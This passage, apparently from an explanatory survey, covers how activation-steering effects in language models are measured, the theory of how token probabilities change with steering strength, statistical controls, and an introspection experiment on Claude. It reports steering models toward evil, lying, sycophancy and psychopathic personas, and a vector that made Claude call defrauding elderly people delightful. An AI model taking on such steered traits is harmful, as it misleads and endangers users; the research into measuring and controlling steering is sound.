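Eight of the ten tokens that rose most were related to weddings or romance. The tokens that fell most had no common theme and moved less. But in percentage points, "Image" lost 4.9 and "bride" gained only 0.5, so a ranking by change in probability would have put an unrelated word well ahead of "bride".

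The exceptions among the rising tokens were "OG" and "08". Turner and colleagues suggest that the model stores them in directions that overlap with those for wedding words. Chance could also explain their rise, because the list contains only the most extreme of thousands of tokens, some of which may have occurred little more than 20 times.

This average covers only places where the token did come next, so an edit that made "bride" more likely everywhere would also score well. Testing on unrelated text would expose such an edit, because raising the probability of "bride" there lowers the probability of the correct tokens. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unedited model's, and compares the vector with putting the word "weddings" before each sentence.

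| | Wedding vector | The word "weddings" in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences about weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Other sentences | 0.994 | 1.132 |

A ratio of 0.875 means that the correct token's typical probability rose by 14 per cent. On other sentences, the extra word made prediction noticeably worse, but the vector did not. In a separate general-knowledge test, the vector barely changed how often the right answer was among the model's top predictions.

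This is good evidence that a mild edit can be specific to its topic, and Turner and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-J. It is weaker evidence on whether vectors are better than prompts, because nobody would prompt for text about weddings by putting a stray word in front of every sentence.

### Emotion vectors and Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences by comparing two logits. They wrote 64 activities, ranging from explaining science in simple terms to planning a terrorist attack. They then asked the model which of two activities, labelled (A) and (B), it would prefer, and began its reply with an opening bracket so that the next token had to be a letter. They counted the letter with the higher logit as the model's choice.

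Each pair of the 64 activities appeared in both orders, for a total of 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs. Using both orders balances out any general preference for one letter. Each activity received an Elo rating based on these choices. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

Next, they asked how the model would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector was present at the tokens naming it. Across the 64 activities, the presence of "blissful" correlated with the Elo rating at 0.71, and the presence of "hostile" at −0.74.

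To test whether the vectors affected the choices, they split the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector to the tokens of one group, at a relative strength of 0.5 in the middle layers, left the other group unchanged, and repeated all the comparisons. Adding "blissful" raised ratings by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across all 35 vectors tested, the change in rating closely tracked each vector's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

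Elo is a log-odds scale. In the standard version, 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so 212 points multiply them by 3.4. The gap between the edited and unedited activities probably grew by more than 212 points. The 64 original ratings average exactly 1,500, and if the new ones do too, the unedited activities must have lost 212 points on average. The gap would then have grown by 424 points, enough to turn an even match into a 92 per cent chance of winning for the edited activity.

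Each comparison records only which logit is higher, so the ratings don't reflect shifts that leave the choice unchanged. If A's logit goes from 3 below B's to 1 below, the model still picks B. The ratings change because some choices flip among thousands of pairs at varying distances from a tie.

A more serious problem is that an edit at this strength may replace the activity instead of changing the model's attitude to it. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to describe some of the activities while they added the vectors. With "blissful" at 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people delightful and heartwarming. At 0.5, it wrote about brightening someone's day and didn't mention fraud. The correlation of 0.85 doesn't rule this out, since replacing an activity with something pleasant or unpleasant would also shift the ratings in the expected direction. The rating changes at lower strengths,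 which Sofroniew and colleagues also plot, are therefore better evidence about preferences.

The experiment also shows why we cannot use a correlation to choose which layer to edit. The correlations of "blissful" and "hostile" with preference varied little across layers, but adding the vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers.

### Longer answers, word lists and rare words

Many answers take more than one token. The probability of a two-token answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the second given the first. If an edit raises the first from 5 to 10 per cent and the second from 60 to 90 per cent, the answer's probability rises from 3 to 9 per cent. Measuring only the first token would show a doubling instead of a tripling. The first token can also begin other words, as "br" begins both "bread" and "broken".

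For an answer of several tokens, the experimenter can add up the tokens' log-probabilities, each calculated given the answer tokens before it. Longer answers have lower totals, so it is safest to compare the same answer with and without the edit.

A word list has to match the model's tokens. In GPT-2, "weddings" with a space before it is one token, while "Weddings" without a space is three. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that fragments such as "happ" replaced whole words in models that split text more finely.

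Some concepts have no good list of tokens to measure. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered models very strongly, the most likely tokens for joy included "happiness" and "laughter", but those for apathy included "okay" and "probably", and those for sycophancy included "you". Counting "you" as a sign of sycophancy would flag a lot of text that isn't sycophantic. The experimenter should also choose the list before looking at the edited model, because a list of the tokens that rose most will always make the edit look successful.

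It also helps to track words for other concepts, because a vector can change their probabilities too. Sofroniew and colleagues added emotion vectors at a strength of 0.5 and measured the probabilities of 12 emotion words. After "He feels", each vector made its own word more likely and the others less likely. After "I feel", some vectors also raised the probabilities of related words. The "desperate" vector raised "angry", "guilty", "afraid" and "nervous", and the "sad" vector raised "loving".

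The emotions were much less visible in the sampled replies that began with "I feel". In one reply with "angry" added, the model said it was functioning properly. A clear shift in the probability of one word therefore doesn't guarantee a visible change in the text, so effects on free text need to be tested separately.

Sampling can hide real shifts too. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's words can become several times more likely and still be too rare to appear. If an edit raises the probability that "bride" comes next fivefold, to 0.65 per cent, about half of all experiments that draw 100 next tokens would not contain it. The sampling settings can make this worse. Turner and colleagues drew only from the most probable tokens that together made up 30 per cent of the distribution, so a word outside that group could appear only if the edit made it probable enough to enter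 the group.

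## How the probabilities change as the strength grows

As an edit gets stronger, the probabilities of most words for the concept rise, peak and then fall, while a few words come to dominate. Taimeskhanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) derived this pattern in a simplified model and then looked for it in eleven real ones.

### A model with an exact solution

In the simplified model, a concept is a set of tokens, and each token belongs to exactly one concept. If the vocabulary were the letters a, b, c, A, B and C, the lower-case letters could be one concept and the upper-case letters another. Each context (the text before the next token) contains tokens from only one concept, as "aab" does. The next token can come from any concept, but every token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of another.

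The model has no attention or feed-forward layers. For each context, it stores a hidden state h, a vector of freely trainable numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix W to get the logits. Training adjusts h and W until the predicted probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the data. The concept vector v is the mean hidden state of contexts with the target concept minus the mean hidden state of an equal number of contexts without it.

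Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real contexts mix several concepts, and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to a definite set of words. They defend the assumption of perfect training by arguing that language models memorise much of their training data. The largest simplification is probably that the theory has no later blocks or normalisation between the edit and the logits, so it fits an edit near the end of a real network better than one in the middle.

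### Why each logit moves in a straight line

After an edit with raw coefficient α, the logits are

W(h + αv) = Wh + αWv

The first term is the unedited logits, and the second is α times a fixed list of numbers, one for each token. Each token's logit therefore changes linearly with α, and its slope, M(z), is the same in every context.

Because v is a difference between two average hidden states, Wv is a difference between two average logits. In a perfectly trained model, a token's logit is the logarithm of its probability plus a constant that all tokens in that context share. Softmax ignores such constants, which leaves

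M(z) = average of ln p(z) over contexts with the concept − average of ln p(z) over contexts without it

A token that is 20 times as likely after joyful text as after neutral text has a slope of ln 20, or about 3. (The paper calls M(z) the token's log-odds, although it compares probabilities rather than odds.)

Softmax turns the shifted logits into

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / Σ p(k) exp(αM(k))

The edit multiplies each token's original probability by exp(αM(z)), and the denominator rescales the results so that they sum to one. Differentiating with respect to α gives

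rate of change of p_α(z) = p_α(z) × (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average slope over the vocabulary, weighted by the current probabilities. A token gains probability while its slope is above this average and loses probability once its slope is below it.

As α grows, probability moves towards tokens with higher slopes, so the average slope keeps rising. It eventually exceeds every token's slope except the highest. The probability of the token with the highest slope rises throughout, that of the token with the lowest slope falls throughout, and every other token's probability rises to a single peak and then falls.

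### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model can continue "I feel" with only three words, and that their probabilities after neutral and joyful text are as follows.

| Token | After neutral text | After joyful text | Slope M |
|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 90% | 20% | −1.50 |
| happy | 9% | 60% | 1.90 |
| ecstatic | 1% | 20% | 3.00 |

Adding the joy vector after neutral text then gives these probabilities:

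| α | fine | happy | ecstatic | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.01% | −1.49 |
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 6% | −0.09 |
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 0.6% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 2.42 |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 3.6% | 96.4% | 2.96 |

The probability of "happy" peaks at 63 per cent when α is about 1.25, the point where the average slope reaches 1.90. The logit of "happy" keeps rising after that, but its probability falls because the logit of "ecstatic" rises faster.

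At α = 1, the edited probabilities exactly match those after joyful text, because the vector is the difference between the two contexts. Larger values of α extrapolate beyond anything in the data and favour "ecstatic" because it is more distinctive of joyful text, even though "happy" is three times as common there. This is one reason strong edits can read like a caricature of the concept.

A token's probability can peak even if its logit stays constant. Suppose we add a very rare fourth word, "hungry", with a slope of 0. Its probability would rise by 43 per cent up to α = 0.53, as "fine" became less likely, and then fall as the joyful words came to dominate. An increase in an unrelated word's probability at low strength therefore doesn't show that the vector contains that word.

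Tokens outside the target concept always peak at a lower strength α than tokens inside it, because their slopes are zero or negative and the target tokens' slopes are all positive. Over some range of strengths, then, other tokens are already becoming less likely while most target tokens are still becoming more likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest looking for a usable strength in that range.

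The strength at which a word's probability peaks also depends on the prompt. Joyful text already gives the probabilities in the α = 1 row before any vector is added, and "happy" then peaks at an added α of only 0.25. A strength that suits a neutral prompt can therefore be too high for a prompt that already contains the concept.

### The probability of a whole concept

The combined probability of "happy" and "ecstatic" rises from 10 per cent at α = 0 to 40 at 0.5, 80 at 1 and 99.4 at 2. This is an S-shaped curve, and it keeps rising after "happy" has started to fall. If P is the total probability of a set of tokens, the general result is

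rate of change of ln[P/(1 − P)] = average slope inside the set − average slope outside it

Each average is again weighted by the current probabilities. The difference is always positive for the target concept, so P always rises. In the example, the concept's log-odds rise by 3.6 between α = 0 and α = 1, and by 3.8 between α = 1 and α = 2. The line steepens slightly because "ecstatic" has a higher slope than "happy" and displaces it.

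Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the curve using the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which has the same S-shape but runs from −1 to 1. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024), von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues had already observed a tanh-like trend in real models. They also found that strong edits turned the output into gibberish.

For other concepts, the outcome depends on their tokens' slopes. If all of a concept's tokens have lower slopes than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls steadily as the strength grows. If none of its tokens has the highest or lowest slope, its probability approaches zero as the strength becomes very large in either direction. The paper's commentary describes this probability as returning to its unsteered value, but the theorem gives a change equal to minus the original probability, so it drops to zero.

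This conflicts with an earlier result by Park and colleagues (2024), who predicted that the probability of off-target concepts stays constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differences in assumptions and definitions. Park and colleagues assumed that different concepts have perpendicular directions and that the vector is the true concept direction. However, a vector computed as a difference of means can include parts of other concepts.

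Sampling may also have hidden changes in rare words. Results may also disagree because some are based on ratios and others on totals. Two off-target tokens with equal slopes keep the same ratio at every strength, even as both probabilities fall toward zero. A test that compares French with English words could therefore show no effect from a joy vector that was making both less likely.

### The cost to ordinary prediction

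Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, so it is the logarithm of perplexity. For small α, its increase is approximately

½ α² × (variance of the slopes M, averaged over contexts)

There is no linear term in α because perfect training has already minimised the cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is almost flat near its minimum, so a small step in any direction increases it very little.

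In the three-token example, an edit of strength 0.1 after neutral text raises the probability of the joyful words by 3.6 percentage points and the cross-entropy by 0.006. An edit of strength 0.2 raises the probability by 8.4 points and the cross-entropy by 0.027, about four times the increase at 0.1. The probability gain grows roughly in proportion to the strength and the cross-entropy increase grows with its square, so weaker edits gain more probability for each unit of added cross-entropy.

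Taimeskhanov and colleagues present this as the first theoretical account of how performance depends on steering strength. Wolf, Wies and colleagues reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024). They proved an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer and showed that, near zero strength, this limit falls with the square of the strength. They modeled the edit as random noise in the logits of the leading answers to an unrelated question. The newer theorem gives an exact coefficient instead of a limit, but only for the simplified model.

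The paper also concludes that steering necessarily harms overall performance, which is too strong for a real model on arbitrary text. If training is imperfect, or the text differs from the training data, the same derivation leaves a term proportional to α:

α × (average slope of the tokens the model predicts − average slope of the tokens that occur)

On text with more wedding words than the model expects, this term is negative for a wedding vector, so a weak edit improves prediction. This fits the drop in perplexity on wedding sentences that Turner and colleagues measured in GPT-2-XL. The theorem applies better to broad samples of text that resemble the training data.

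### The limit at very large strength

In the simplified model, the probability of the token with the highest slope approaches 1 as the strength grows. A real transformer normalises the residual stream before computing the logits, which prevents the logits from growing without limit.

The simplest case is an edit immediately before a final RMSNorm, at right angles to the hidden state. Write y_h for the unedited logits and y_v for the logits that the model would compute from the concept vector alone. With relative strength c, the edited logits are

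y = (y_h + c y_v) / √(1 + c²)

For a token with y_h = 0 and y_v = 10, the logit is 1.0 at c = 0.1, 2.9 at 0.3, 4.5 at 0.5, 7.1 at 1 and 9.5 at 3. The straight line is accurate to about 4 per cent up to c = 0.3. The curve then flattens and approaches 10.

An edit in the middle of the network also changes what the later blocks write, but Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the limit is the same. As α grows without bound in either direction,

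y(α) → W · Norm(±v)

The later blocks' contribution stays bounded, so as the edit grows, the output eventually depends only on the normalised concept vector and the unembedding matrix. At that point the prompt has no influence and a stronger edit changes nothing, so cross-entropy levels off too.

Turner and colleagues had described the same mechanism in GPT-2-XL. If an edit makes the stream 100 times its usual length and the remaining blocks together add five times the usual length, those blocks can turn the edited stream by no more than 3 degrees. Turner and colleagues made a huge edit at layer 20 and decoded a prediction from each layer. The predictions at the edited positions were already settled at layer 20.

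The theorem requires an edit at every token position. If only some tokens are edited, the others keep their own hidden states, and attention passes on only normalised information from the edited ones. This may explain two results that puzzled Turner and colleagues. Adding "Anger" minus "Calm" with a coefficient of 2,000 still gave readable text, while a wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 ruined the text. The anger vector changed only two tokens near the start of a prompt of about 20, whereas the wedding vector changed most of an eight-token prompt. The prompts and vectors also differed in other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test that adds the same vector to different numbers of tokens.

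### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on a one-layer GPT, three sizes of GPT-2, two of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying, mathematics and sycophancy. For each concept, Gemma 3 12B generated 500 texts that expressed it. The comparison texts either expressed the opposite concept, or the model under test generated them from an empty prompt. In the main experiments, the researchers added the difference of means to every prompt token at one middle layer.

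**Single tokens.** The probabilities of most tracked tokens rose, peaked and fell, while a few kept rising. This also happened when only the last token was edited, when the vector was scaled to length 1, or when it was built from just 10 texts in each group. However, the tracked tokens were the eight most likely at a coefficient of 200, so their probabilities were bound to have risen at some point. The later falls are therefore better evidence for the theory than the rises.

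The tokens that dominated at high strength generally weren't those with the most extreme M, except when the edit was at the last layer. One would expect this if the blocks after an earlier edit change which tokens it makes more likely. The theory therefore predicts the shape of the curves better than which tokens will dominate.

**Whole concepts.** At each strength, the steered model wrote 32 completions for each of 12 prompts, or 384 in all, and Gemma 3 12B judged whether each one expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, but the paper's appendix describes the prediction as only partially verified, "more often true than false". These were the main exceptions:

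| Case | What happened | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Erratic curves | Steering generally works less well there |
| Llama 2 7B | Less consistent curves than in other models | None |
| Lying | Less regular curves than for joy | The concept is harder |
| Some layers and concepts | The concept faded over a range of strengths | Punctuation became the most likely token |
| Evil in Gemma 3 1B | A rise, a dip and another rise | The judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil |

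In the last case, a stricter prompt for the judge removed most of the early rise. Three judges trained to follow instructions gave similar S-shaped curves, while a small base model was unreliable.

Text that scores at the top of the S-curve can be incoherent. The judge's standard instructions were to accept any word related to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a model that only repeated "joyful" would get full marks. Scores that also require coherent text can rise and then fall as the strength increases.

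As predicted, cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text was U-shaped around zero strength and flat at large strengths in all the models tested. The quadratic growth that Von Rütte and colleagues reported therefore applies only near zero. Accuracy on MMLU also fell as the strength of the evil vector increased.

The experiments plot these curves against the raw coefficient, so they support the predicted shapes but don't show where the curves would bend in another model.

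### Steering as a shift in log-odds

The S-curve is simplest when there are only two possible answers. Each answer then has one slope, so the log-odds change by the same amount for every unit of strength. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) bases an account of steering on this relation and extends that account to prompts that contain examples.

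They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say various statements, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what it wants. The answer had to be yes or no, and they measured the probability of the answer that matched a persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one. Before each question, they placed up to 128 earlier questions with matching answers. They also added a difference-of-means vector at layer 12, and fitted

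ln[p/(1 − p)] = aα + b + gNˢ

Here p is the probability of the matching answer, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds with no edit and no examples. The constant a measures the effect of the edit, and g measures the effect of the examples. An exponent s below 1 makes each additional example have less effect.

For example, let a = 2 and b = −4, with no examples in the prompt. Raising α from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 takes p from 2 per cent to 12, 50 and 88 per cent. Each step adds 2 to the log-odds, but the behaviour seems to appear suddenly. Examples and edits can also replace each other. With g = 1 and s = 0.5, reaching 50 per cent takes 16 examples without the edit and 4 at α = 1.

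Bigelow and colleagues interpret the formula through Bayes' rule, in which the log-odds of a hypothesis are its prior log-odds plus the weight of the evidence. They treat the examples as evidence that the persona applies, and the edit as a change to the prior.

At strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with average behaviour, both in this model and in Llama-3.1-70B. A high correlation is easier to reach when p stays close to 100 per cent over long stretches, so predicting the number of examples needed to cross 50 per cent is a harder test. The correlation on that test was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 in Qwen-2.5-7B. These results are good evidence that the effects of edits and examples add up in log-odds, but they don't show that the model performs Bayesian inference, since the formula is also an ordinary logistic regression on α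 and Nˢ.

The token-based theory does not explain this result, because the matching answer was "Yes" for half of the statements and "No" for the other half. A vector that gave each token a fixed slope would push every question towards the same answer, which would help on one half and hurt on the other. The edit must have worked through later blocks that combined the persona with the statement. The log-odds can therefore change linearly with strength even for a concept that has no words of its own.

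In Llama-3.1-8B, the linear relationship held only for coefficients between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the other two. With much larger coefficients, the probability of the matching answer drifted to 50 per cent, even after many examples. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent these concepts linearly in only part of its hidden-state space. A simpler explanation is that a very large edit overwhelms the prompt, so the model gives the same answer to every question, and any fixed answer matches the persona half the time.

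The same limit restricts a theorem by Wolf and colleagues. They prove that the probability of the desired behaviour stays above a tanh curve that approaches 1 as the edit grows. Equivalently, the log-odds rise at least in proportion to the edit's strength. The proof assumes that the edit's effect on the last hidden state keeps growing and keeps separating good answers from bad ones, but normalisation eventually stops the effect from growing.

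Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the whole curve in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. For each prompt, they took one answer that expressed the concept and one that expressed its opposite, and computed two quantities:

- preference = ln P(answer with the concept) − ln P(opposite answer)
- utility = the log-odds of the two answers' combined probability

As the strength grew, preference changed linearly at first, then curved and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and declined on both sides. Small trained changes to the weights gave curves of the same shape, so the pattern isn't specific to added vectors.

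Xu and colleagues hypothesise that hidden states on ordinary text occupy a limited region, and that the decline occurs because later blocks decode states outside it less reliably. This is plausible, but normalisation alone can explain why preference levels off. Their measure of utility also has a weakness, because it falls whenever the model moves probability away from the two chosen answers, even to others that are just as good.

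The straight part of the curve justifies summarising a vector by a single slope, as Tan and colleagues do with steerability. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* fits that slope to the average logit difference over a whole test set. The average can be much more regular than the responses to individual prompts, and Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula also fitted averages better than individual results.

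*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* offers a geometric explanation for the differences between prompts. It drops the assumption that concepts are at right angles. Each prompt then has a main axis for the change towards the concept, and the plane perpendicular to it determines how sensitive the prompt is to steering. Some sectors of the plane help to activate the concept, while others suppress or delay it. Two prompts could therefore respond differently to the same well-aligned vector at the same strength. In the simplified model, by contrast, the slopes are the same for every prompt and only the starting probabilities differ.

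## Checking that the concept caused the shift

A clear shift in next-token probabilities could have a cause other than the concept. Any vector of the same length might produce it, the vector might raise the probability of a particular answer letter, or the shift might appear by chance at the chosen layer and strength. Each control in the table tests one alternative explanation.

| Control | Rival explanation | Result that counts against it |
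|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal length | Any edit of this size shifts the measure | They shift it much less |
| Vectors from shuffled labels | The texts or the averaging method produce the shift, whatever the labels | They shift it much less |
| Random directions with equal KL divergence on unrelated prompts | The concept vector just disturbs the model more | They shift it much less |
| A competing concept's vector | The vector favours a whole category, such as all cities | It reverses the contrast |
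| Reassigned answer letters | The vector favours a letter | The shift follows the meaning |
| Held-out concepts | The chosen layer and strength worked by luck | The effect persists on new concepts |

### Random directions of equal length

To make a random direction, a program draws one normally distributed number for each dimension and scales the vector to the length of the edit. This random vector is nearly perpendicular to the concept vector.

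A single random direction is a weak control because it can have a sizeable effect of its own. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. With N random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1). If the concept vector has a larger effect than all of 20 random directions, the p-value is about 0.05, and reaching 0.01 requires 99 random directions.

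Some concept vectors fail the comparison with random vectors. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and compared each chosen vector with 20 random ones. For one model, CheXOne, all three chosen vectors scored within or near the range of the random vectors. Without this comparison, the change in score would have looked like an effect of the concept.

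Random directions also do damage, so it can help to compare the kind of damage as well as the amount. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this for the three Qwen features whose joint subtraction filled recipes with placeholders, using random edits that changed the length and angle of the hidden states by the same amount. The random edits reduced the text's lexical diversity by about a third but produced placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 completions, compared with 7 of 72 when the three features were subtracted. The placeholders therefore came from the particular directions rather than the size of the edit.

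### Matching the disturbance instead of the length

Two edits of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore match edits on KL divergence over unrelated prompts. For a small edit of length s along a direction v̂,

KL ≈ ½ s² v̂ᵀF v̂

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the model's predictions react to a small change in each direction. If v̂ᵀF v̂ is 4 for the concept direction and 1 for a random one, the random edit has to be twice as long to cause the same divergence. A control of equal length would be too weak in this case. It can also be too strong, as with the random vectors that disturbed GPT-2-XL more than an anger vector of the same length did.

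Luo and colleagues adjusted the length of every edit until its KL divergence on neutral prompts, over 16 tokens, was between 0.09 and 0.11. They chose the lengths without looking at the behaviour under test, so the adjustment could not favour any direction. In the main test, they used a vector against sycophancy at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B and measured the logit difference between two answers to each of 128 questions. The concept vector raised this difference by 4.23 on average.

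| Control directions (320 of each) | 95th percentile of the shift | Number that beat the concept vector | Standard deviation of the cosine with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random in all dimensions | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random within the top eight principal components | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled labels | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

The fully random directions still raised the difference by 1.12 on average, about a quarter of the concept vector's effect. If a direction's effect depended only on its alignment with the concept, the random directions' effects would average to zero. Part of the shift can therefore come from any disturbance to the model, perhaps because it weakens the model's tendency to give the sycophantic answer.

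Subtracting the same vector helps to separate the two effects. In this test, subtraction lowered the difference by 3.90. The part of the effect that depends on the edit's sign is 4.07, half the gap between the two results, and the part common to both signs is 0.17, their average. Most of this vector's effect therefore depends on whether it is added or subtracted.

Luo and colleagues required the seventh-lowest of the 128 individual shifts, as well as the average, to beat the controls. The seventh-lowest was −1.5, so at least seven questions moved the wrong way by 1.5 or more, and the vector failed this part of the test against all three kinds of control.

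### Shuffled labels that keep the concept

A shuffled-label control swaps the two texts in randomly chosen pairs and then computes the mean difference as usual. The texts, their format and the method stay the same, so this seems to be the strictest of the three controls.

But the shuffled vector often still contains the concept. If every pair differed by the same vector d, the shuffled average would be a small multiple of d, positive or negative, and scaling it to full strength would give back the original vector or its opposite. Real pairs also differ in other ways, so the overlap is only partial. In Luo and colleagues' test, a quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the concept vector, and the four that outperformed the concept vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93.

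Using more pairs doesn't solve this. With n pairs, the part of the shuffled average that lies along the concept shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but so does the rest, so the angle between the shuffled vector and the concept varies about as much as before. Swapping exactly half of the pairs is better because it cancels whatever all pairs share. Luo and colleagues used a balanced design like this in a later test, where vectors that switch a model from English to French beat all three kinds of control in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Reporting the cosines as well takes little extra work because it requires no further runs of the model.

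Among all 960 control directions, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the concept vector had 73 per cent of its effect, and those at about 0.7 had 91 per cent. A vector that beats random directions is therefore much better than an unrelated one, but it may not be the best or only direction for the concept. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model. Raj ran all three kinds of control on 109 edits, and the controls' average gains were close to zero, compared with 0.124 for the learned vectors.

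### Vectors for something close to the concept

Random controls can't show whether a vector represents the concept itself or something related to it. A vector meant to reduce flattery, for example, could make the model disagree with users in general. Luo and colleagues tested for this with pairs of prompts about the same fact, one from a user who had it wrong and one from a user who had it right. In all four combinations of two models and two scoring methods, the vector made the correct answer more likely when the user was wrong. In three of the four, it also made the correct answer less likely when the user was right, which an experiment with only mistaken users would have missed.

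A vector can also correspond to an answer's letter instead of its meaning. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about social behaviour in which A always meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then assigned the meanings to different letters without changing the vectors.

With the original letters, the vectors raised the log-probability of the target answer relative to its alternative by 4.63, averaged over four models. When the letters were reassigned so that A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal", the same vectors still favoured the old letters by 3.00, while the contrast between the intended meanings fell by 0.33. On another dataset, about moral judgments, the vectors' effect depended more on the meaning than on the letter. Experimenters therefore need to repeat this relabelling test for each new vector,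 which requires only a new set of prompts.

For concepts such as cities and people, a competing concept's vector provides a similar check. If a Paris vector raises "Paris" and "Tokyo" equally, it probably represents cities in general. The experimenter can measure

log p(Paris words) − log p(Tokyo words)

and require that the Paris vector raise this contrast, that the Tokyo vector lower it, and that random vectors do neither. The Tokyo vector is a demanding control because it comes from the same kind of text and the same method.

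### Does steering work better in larger models?

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen used this contrast to examine an apparent scaling law. They first added an unscaled difference-of-means vector to five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using the same raw coefficient and relative depth in each, and measured the probability of the target's first token. The effect grew steadily with model size, which looks like an ability that emerges with scale.

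However, the edits were not comparable across models, because the same coefficient moved the hidden state by 12 to 27 per cent of its norm. Wu and colleagues therefore set the size of each edit as a fraction of the activation norm, replaced the first-token probability with the contrast between two concepts, and chose the layer and strength on held-out data.

For the last step, they divided 24 concepts into four groups. They tested three layers at five strengths each, chose the best of the 15 combinations on three of the groups, and scored it on the fourth. They repeated this until each group had been held out once. Scoring the winning combination on the same concepts used to choose it would make it look better than it is. If 15 independent settings all had a true effect of zero, the largest measured effect would still average 1.7 standard errors above zero.

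The table gives the share of concepts that passed all three tests (target, competing concept and random directions) and the mean change in the contrast.

| Qwen3 model | Pass rate, fixed layer and strength | Pass rate, held-out selection | Change in contrast, held-out selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
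| 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

With held-out selection, the effect was significantly positive at every model size and showed no significant trend with size (slope 0.31 per doubling, 95 per cent interval −0.11 to 0.73). The column for a fixed layer and strength could suggest that larger models are harder to steer, the reverse of the first result. But that column used a layer two-thirds of the way through the network with c = 1, whereas the layer from held-out selection was always about 80 per cent of the way through.

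As the edit strength c increased, the contrast rose, peaked at a low or intermediate strength that varied by model, and then fell. A comparison at one fixed strength can therefore measure one model near its peak and another well past it.

Differences in edit size cannot fully explain the original trend. As a fraction of the activation norm, the edit made with the raw coefficient rose and fell from one model to the next, while the measured effect rose steadily. Wu and colleagues separately varied the unit of strength and the method of choosing the layer and strength, using the contrast as the readout throughout. Even with raw units and a fixed setting, the slope was no longer significant (0.22, interval −0.02 to 0.62), so changing the readout was enough to remove the significant trend.

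They conclude that correcting any one of the three choices removes the trend. This experiment supports that conclusion only for the readout, because every version of the experiment used the contrast. It doesn't show whether correcting only the units, while keeping the first-token probability, would also remove the trend. The evidence for the readout is also weaker than it sounds, because the interval starts at −0.02 and so only just includes zero.

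The five models are too few and too varied to settle whether steering gets easier with scale. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the main interval allows anything from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3 in an effect that averages 12. Even this is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling concepts and ignores how much separately trained models differ. A straight line through the five effects in the table has almost the same slope, 0.30 per doubling, but treating the models as a sample gives an interval for that slope from about −3.7 to 4.3.

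The evidence that the effect exists at every size is much stronger. The effect also appeared in five models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, where the contrast rose by 4.5 to 22.9. But text can be unusable even when the contrast is higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, a Paris vector produced a fluent story at a strength of 0.2 and endless repetitions of "Parisian" at 0.35. The lowest nonzero strength in the Qwen3 search was 0.25.

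### When an edit raises "yes" to everything

A debate about whether models can notice edits to their own hidden states exposed another false effect. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, then added a concept vector and asked whether they detected an injection. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. The production models reported no injections in 100 trials without an edit. Random vectors had to be longer to have any effect, and even then the model noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

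A vector could also produce such reports by making the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey checked this by adding the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers.

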